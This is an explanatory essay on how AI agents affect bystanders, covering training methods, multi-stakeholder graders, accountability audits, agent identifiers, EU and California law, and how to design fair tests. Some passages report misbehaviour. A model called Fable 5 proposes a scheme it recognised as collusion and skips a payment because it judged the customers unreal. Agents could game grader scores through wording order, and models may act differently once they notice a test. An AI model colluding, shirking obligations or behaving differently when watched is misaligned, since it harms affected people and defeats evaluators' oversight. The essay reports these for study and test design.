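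Asking more people will not necessarily fix this. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) analyses what happens when developers pool many people's preferences without recording whose they are. Under a standard model of how people choose between two responses, the damage to overall welfare is concentrated on questions where the training data misrepresents people's preferences and the answers matter a lot when the system is used. Questions that affect bystanders could easily meet both conditions.

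Developers can write rules about bystanders and train models to follow them. In one common method, a model drafts a response, criticises it against a written principle and revises it. Developers then train the model on the revised version. Anthropic uses a written constitution to train its Claude models. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) says the company wants Claude to be helpful to the people it works with "as well as to society".

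Riedl and Desai argued in 2025 that training of this general kind makes it increasingly unlikely that an agent with an innocent task will find and carry out a plan that overtly harms others. The business simulations since then are evidence against this. Anthropic's Fable 5 identified one of its schemes as collusion and proposed it anyway. Even if training did prevent overt harm, it might not prevent the harm an agent causes by making many ordinary bookings.

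Rules can also go into the prompt instead of the training. *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (2025) tested models that had to allocate resources among others, and found that instructions encouraging fairness made their allocations fairer. Promised rewards and threatened penalties worked better than moral arguments, but none of these removed the models' underlying tendency to favor a greater total benefit. An employer can therefore expect a clause about bystanders in an agent's instructions to help somewhat.

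Later training could also undo any concern for others that a model has learned, since companies have strong reasons to keep making their agents more helpful to users. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that agents trained for safety and then for helpfulness kept 84 percent of their safety gains. The agents worked on tasks with simulated tools, and another language model scored their actions for safety and helpfulness. The tasks did not call for refusal, and refusing could itself be dangerous, as when someone asks an agent to send firefighters. This makes the result more relevant to bystanders than tests of whether a chatbot will explain how to make a bomb, but a language model's safety score is an indirect measure of what happens to people outside the conversation.

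### Graders that represent each person

A grader is a model that scores another model's work during training. In principle, one grader could represent the user and others could represent the people affected. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to this on group travel plans, where one traveller might want quiet places to take photographs and another might not be able to walk far.

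Asking a single grader to judge a whole plan worked poorly because the weight it gave each traveller depended on how the plan was written. In one example, discussing the travellers in a different order raised a plan's score from 3.5 to 5.5, although the itinerary was identical. An agent trained on such scores could learn to discuss people in whichever order scores highest instead of serving them better.

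The researchers scored each traveller's satisfaction separately and fixed the weights before seeing any plan, giving more weight to travellers whose needs are harder to meet. In their example, three travellers have satisfaction scores of 0.40, 0.95 and 0.80. With equal weights, the plan gets a fairly good score of 0.72. If the first traveller has the most demanding needs and gets a weight of 0.67, the score falls to 0.55, so the agent can no longer do well by pleasing only the travellers who are easy to satisfy.

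They used these scores to train a language model and tested it on 650 travel-planning tasks. Average group satisfaction rose from 6.17 to 7.07, and a measure of fairness rose from 48.1 to 49.8. Three other grading methods also increased satisfaction, but reduced fairness to between 46 and 47. The gain in fairness is small, but the comparison suggests that training on a poor grader can make a model less fair.

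The agent was supposed to serve all of these travellers, and they had stated what they wanted, whereas a bystander hasn't told the agent anything. Each of the ten colleagues could have a grader, but someone would first have to find out what they needed. A colleague could also make her interests count for more by listing extra requirements, just as she could by exaggerating how hard it would be to leave.

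*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) describes language models that learned to cooperate in two-player games where each player could gain at the other's expense. They did so partly by punishing greedy players. This training might help two managers' agents get along, but it wouldn't protect a pedestrian, who has no way to punish a delivery robot.

### Simulating the people affected

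Developers could also have a model predict how its advice would affect people other than the user. In *Beyond Reactive Safety*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a system that predicts a chain of events that might follow if someone acted on a model's advice. The system then identifies the groups those events would affect, such as small business owners or rural communities, and generates the concerns each group might have. The model rewrites its advice in light of those concerns. The researchers trained models to prefer the rewritten versions, so that the models would give better advice without running the simulation each time.

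One test of the simulation used a disguised version of the Volkswagen emissions scandal. An engineer asks for software that detects when a car is being tested for emissions and changes how the engine runs. The model at first explained how to build it, but strongly advised against it after the simulation predicted investigations and a public outcry. The second answer was much better, but the paper describes it as highlighting legal and reputational risks, which fall mainly on the carmaker. The bystanders are the people breathing the exhaust, and an answer based on the carmaker's risks protects them only if the carmaker is likely to get caught.

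On existing safety tests, a GPT-4o judge preferred the system's responses to those of strong alternatives more than 70 percent of the time on average. Those tests consist largely of harmful requests, so they barely measure the side effects of innocent ones. Sun and colleagues also wrote 100 prompts that look harmless but could lead to indirect harm, and the system was more than 20 percent better at identifying these. The chains of events it simulated were sometimes wrong, and 71.6 percent of the errors the researchers found in them involved faulty cause and effect.

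*RLHS* (2025) uses simulation more narrowly. A person, or a model playing one, acts on a chatbot's advice, sees a simulated outcome and only then rates the advice. A shopper might be happy with a recommendation until she learns that the product lacks the feature she needs. Rating the advice after seeing the outcome makes it harder for a chatbot to earn good ratings with false reassurance. The user still gives the rating, but the same method could be used to ask a simulated colleague at the end of the month how the bookings had affected her.

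None of these studies trained a language model and then measured whether bystanders were better off. They measured users' or travellers' satisfaction, safety scores and evaluations by other models.

*HarvestBench* (2026) comes closer to measuring harm to outsiders, although it tests agents without training them and the outsiders are animals. The agent's task does not mention animals, and it can avoid killing them only by using extra fuel. The benchmark measures how much extra fuel it will use. Of the four models also tested on TAC, another test of concern for animals, Gemini 2.5 Flash did best on TAC and worst on *HarvestBench*, so an agent that does well on one such test may still be unwilling to use extra fuel to protect animals.

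Researchers could run a similar experiment on the scheduling agent. They could train one copy on the manager's satisfaction alone and another with separate graders for the ten colleagues, then put both in the same simulated office. They could compare how many hours each colleague lost and how many of the manager's 5 hours the second agent gave up.

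## How can outsiders check an agent's treatment of bystanders?

Researchers who put two copies of the scheduling agent in a simulated office could read every booking each copy made, but a colleague in a real office sees only a full calendar. If she suspects that an agent is responsible, she has to rely on what its developer has published, what her employer will tell her and what the law entitles her to know.

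### What the public record contains

Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public papers and documents for a range of features, including ways to challenge an agent. They recorded whether each one described each feature clearly, partially or not at all.

| What the document describes | Clearly | Partially |
|---|---|---|
| Tools the agent can use | 40 | 15 |
| Records of what it did | 37 | 23 |
| Effects on third parties | 30 | 15 |
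| A pause before a consequential action | 6 | 40 |
| An independent check of the result | 4 | 36 |
| A way to undo or repair the effects | 2 | 38 |
| A way for someone to challenge the action | 1 | 28 |

Nearly half of the documents clearly stated that agents affect outsiders, but almost none explained what outsiders could do about it. The single exception in the last row described a general framework for designing AI that people can contest, not a working agent. Many documents were rated "partially" because they mentioned feedback or rollback without giving details. A feedback form counted as a clear way to challenge an action only if the document explained how someone would review the complaint.

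The audit covers only what people have published, so it may miss complaints procedures that exist but are unpublished, though these are not much use to a colleague who doesn't know about them. Also, 46 of the documents are research papers, where there was often no reason to discuss complaints, although the other 17 show a similar pattern. One person did most of the coding and nobody repeated it independently, so the line between "clearly" and "partially" is uncertain.

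### Following one complaint

Shi and DiFranzo propose following an action through seven stages to see where accountability fails. Suppose a manager's agent books the last meeting room on Tuesday morning for two o'clock that day, and a colleague has to interview a job candidate in a café instead.

1. **Permission: who authorised the action, and what does that cover?** The manager told the agent to find rooms. Shi and DiFranzo point out that access to a shared calendar does not include authority to cancel another person's meeting. But the agent cancelled nothing. It booked a free room, as any employee may.
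2. **Action: which change had the consequence?** The agent took the last room.
3. **Trace: what evidence is there, and who can see it?** The agent's log shows the request and the booking, but only the manager can open it. The shared calendar shows the manager's name and doesn't mention an agent.
4. **Checkpoint: what could have stopped the action in time?** Nothing. Shi and DiFranzo would reserve pauses for consequential or hard-to-reverse actions, so they might not require one here either.
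5. **Validation: who checked the result?** The agent confirmed that the manager had a room. Nobody checked whether anyone else still had one.
6. **Recovery: what can someone repair?** The agent could have released the room at any time before two. Afterwards, nobody can move the interview out of the café.
7. **Contestation: who can challenge the action, and who reviews the challenge?** The colleague can complain to the manager, who benefits from the booking.

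Her complaint first fails at the trace, because she can't tell that an agent was involved and will probably blame a busy week. If somebody tells her about the agent, her complaint fails at contestation, because no neutral person is responsible for hearing it. The employer could fix both problems by labelling the agent's bookings and sending objections to the office coordinator.

The seven stages follow one action at a time, so they work better for a cancelled flight than for a shortage of rooms, where the lost hour comes from many ordinary bookings. To make a good case, the colleague would need someone to compile monthly totals from the agent's log of how many scarce rooms the agent took and how often another room would have suited the manager just as well.

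### What a bystander needs to know

To complain effectively, a bystander needs to know that an agent acted, which agent it was, whom it acted for and where to object. She does not need the full log, which could reveal the manager's other meetings. Shi and DiFranzo suggest giving each action an identifier that an affected person can quote, like an order number. They add that companies should keep the evidence long enough for people to discover the problem, but not forever.

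Few agents offer outsiders even basic identification. Staufer and colleagues found that only seven of the 30 products in their index published stable details that websites could use to recognise them. Six products made their traffic look as if it came from an ordinary Chrome browser. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically, which lets a website verify where they came from. These forms of identification are meant for website operators and wouldn't help a colleague find out why a room is full. Companies that sell tools for building business agents generally leave it to their customers, which in an office means the employer, to tell people that they are dealing with AI.

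Several proposals would go further. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) describes identifiers that could link an action to an agent and to its user, developer and deployer. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) proposes giving them to individual instances of a system, such as one chat session, just as aviation authorities can identify a particular Boeing 747 and not only its model. If the manager and the ten colleagues all ran the same scheduling agent, the product's name alone would not show whose copy took the room. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) adds that an identifier could connect an agent to any helper agents it creates.

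These proposals would help counterparties more than bystanders. *IDs for AI Systems* proposes giving information to parties "seeking to interact with that system", but the colleague never sought to interact with it. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* says some counterparties could demand an identifier before dealing with an agent. A roofer could hang up on an agent that called without one, but this doesn't help a pedestrian, who isn't being offered a deal. For bystanders, the identifier has to appear on whatever they come across, such as the calendar entry or the side of the delivery robot.

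*Infrastructure for AI Agents* warns that attackers could steal agents' identifiers or use them to target particular agents and their users. A partial solution is to copy number plates, which anyone can read and report but only certain bodies can trace to an owner. A delivery robot could display a number and a complaints line without revealing who ordered the food. A similar register for online agents might have let Scott Shambaugh reach the unknown operator of the agent that attacked him online, if the operator had registered it.

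### What the law gives people

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act has required developers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) interpret this broadly for agents. An agent that makes bookings or negotiates contracts, for example, should disclose both that it is artificial and whom it is acting for. But Article 50(1) itself mentions only the first of these, and the guidelines are not binding.

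The word "directly" excludes many bystanders. The scheduling agent has to identify itself if it emails the ten colleagues, but probably not if it only makes entries in the calendar software. The Commission also lists automated transcription tools among the systems outside Article 50(1), so someone may have to rely on privacy law to learn that a simple notetaker is transcribing their words.

Most of the other rights concern decisions about a person:

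| Rule | What it provides | Status in December 2026 | Who gets nothing from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 26 | Notice to workers and to people about whom a high-risk system helps make decisions | Starts 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring | People affected by systems outside the high-risk categories |
| AI Act, Article 27 | An assessment of possible harm to people's rights before a high-risk system's first use | Starts 2 December 2027 | People affected by most private employers' systems |
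| AI Act, Article 86 | An explanation of a high-risk system's role in a decision that significantly affects someone | Applies since 2 August 2026, with unclear effect | People who suffer only side effects |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Limits on fully automated decisions with significant effects, usually with a right to human review | In force | People affected by decisions in which a human takes a real part |
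| California's automated decision rules | Notice, access to information and a way to opt out | Start 1 January 2027 | People affected by minor decisions, or by decisions that a qualified human reviews |
| California's risk assessments | An internal assessment, with a summary for the regulator | Began 1 January 2026, with summaries due from April 2028 | People who want to read the assessment themselves |

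The European delays come from an amendment that took effect in July 2026. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that it postponed the main obligations for high-risk systems but not the other parts of the Act. Article 86 was not postponed, but it covers decisions based on high-risk systems in areas listed in an annex to the Act, according to Prighter's *Chapter 9 (Art. 72 — 94)*. The rules that determine which systems count as high-risk don't apply until December 2027, so a company could argue that nobody can use Article 86 before then. Kowalski (2026) noted in August that the Commission's guidance on classifying high-risk systems was still a draft.

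The amended text on EUR-Lex exempts high-risk systems already on the market by December 2027 unless their design later changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private employer could therefore buy a hiring agent in November 2027 and owe job applicants no notice under Article 26 for as long as its design stayed the same. The GDPR would still apply, though White & Case reported in August that proposed changes to it were still under negotiation.

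California's rules on automated decisionmaking apply only to significant decisions, and StateScoop lists areas such as lending, housing, employment, education and health care. According to Manatt's *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits*, the rules exclude a decision if a human understands the software's output, weighs it with other information and has the authority to change the result. According to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025), businesses must send the agency summaries of their risk assessments, but the people at risk may not see them.

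None of these rights would help the ten colleagues much, because booking a meeting room is neither a high-risk use under the AI Act nor a significant decision about anyone. In Europe, this would change if the agent began allocating work according to employees' behaviour or personal traits, which the Act treats as high-risk. These laws mainly protect people about whom a system decides something, whereas a bystander is usually harmed by a decision about someone else. Here, the colleague ends up in a café because of the agent's decision about where the manager will meet.

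Enforcement has a similar gap. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* sets out a maximum fine of €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover for breaking Article 50. This fine gives a developer a strong reason to label its agent's emails, but no reason to make the agent leave a room free for other people.

### A test that changes only the difficulty of leaving

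An outsider with access to an agent could test how it treats people who can't easily get away from it, using scenarios that each have two versions. For example, a manager asks the agent for a room at two o'clock. The agent can either take the last room on the floor, displacing a colleague's meeting, or book one upstairs, a few minutes' walk away. In one version, an email in the agent's inbox mentions that the colleague can transfer to a similar team next week by filling in a form. In the other, the email mentions that her visa ties her to this team. Everything else stays the same, including how much time she would lose.

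The tester counts how often the agent displaces her. Suppose it does so in 10 percent of runs when she can leave easily and 20 percent when she can't. To detect a difference between two rates, p₁ and p₂, each version needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

runs. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 percent when there is no real difference (5 percent significance). The 0.84 gives the test an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of this size if it exists (80 percent power). Here n = 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.16) / 0.01 = 196, so the tester needs about 200 runs per version, or 400 in total.

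Detecting smaller differences takes many more runs. Telling a 10 percent rate from a 15 percent rate takes about 680 runs per version, and telling 1 percent from 2 percent takes about 2,300. A test with 200 runs per version that finds no significant difference therefore hasn't shown that the agent treats everyone alike. The tester should also report both rates, because an agent that displaces the colleague 60 percent of the time in each version is treating people equally badly.

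The runs should cover 200 different situations, each in both versions, because repeating one situation 200 times would not show how the agent behaves in offices generally. The reason the colleague can't leave should also vary. If it were always a visa, the model might be responding to her nationality. Other scenarios could give her a sick parent nearby or a pension she would lose. A third version could mention something irrelevant, such as her new bicycle, to check whether any personal detail changes the agent's choice.

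Few outsiders seem to test agents at all. Staufer and colleagues found documented third-party testing for only three of the 30 agents, and no public information for 135 of the 240 entries on safety, evaluation and social impact. Testers may also struggle to reproduce a particular office's agent, because its behaviour depends on the employer's instructions and tools as well as on the model.

### If the model notices the test

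A model that recognises a test may behave differently than it would in real use. It could behave better because it expects someone to check, or worse, like Fable 5 in the vending-machine simulation, which reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers weren't real.

If the model notices the test equally often in both versions, the rates may be wrong, but the comparison could still be informative. The comparison is more misleading if the model notices mainly in one version. For example, an email about a colleague's visa might look planted by a researcher, and the model might then take special care of her. The agent would appear to protect people who cannot opt out, when it was really responding to signs of a test.

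Testers can reduce this problem by hiding the detail among dozens of ordinary emails and making the two versions equally dramatic. They can also have another model try to distinguish test logs from real office logs. If it succeeds, the scenarios need more work. Even if it fails, the agent may still have noticed signs of a test.

The employer could also run a trial in the real office, with the colleagues' knowledge, by switching the agent on in randomly chosen weeks and comparing how long people spend looking for rooms. The agent would have less reason to treat its bookings as a test, because they would have real consequences. But the trial could not isolate the effect of being unable to leave, because colleagues with visas or sick parents may differ from the others in many ways. The employer would need to run the simulated test as well.

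### Who decides what counts as harm

The manager gains from the bookings and the developer wants managers as customers, so neither is a neutral judge of the harm. A language model can grade thousands of runs cheaply, but small changes in wording can alter its scores, as happened with the group travel plans. Shi and DiFranzo warn that a checker may miss the same things as the agent if it uses the same model and evidence.

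The colleagues know best what losing a room does to them, though some might exaggerate to get rid of the agent. Testers could address this by asking people in their position to define harm before the test starts. They might decide that losing a room for a job interview counts, but moving an informal chat to the kitchen doesn't. Software can then apply most of the definition to the agent's log, without anyone judging individual runs.

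Human reviewers can decide the unclear cases, but they shouldn't know which version they are reading. A reviewer who has read about the colleague's visa may feel sorry for her and count a loss they would otherwise ignore, which would make the agent look harsher towards people who can't leave. At least two people should review each unclear case separately. If they often disagree, the tester needs a clearer definition of harm before publishing a rate.
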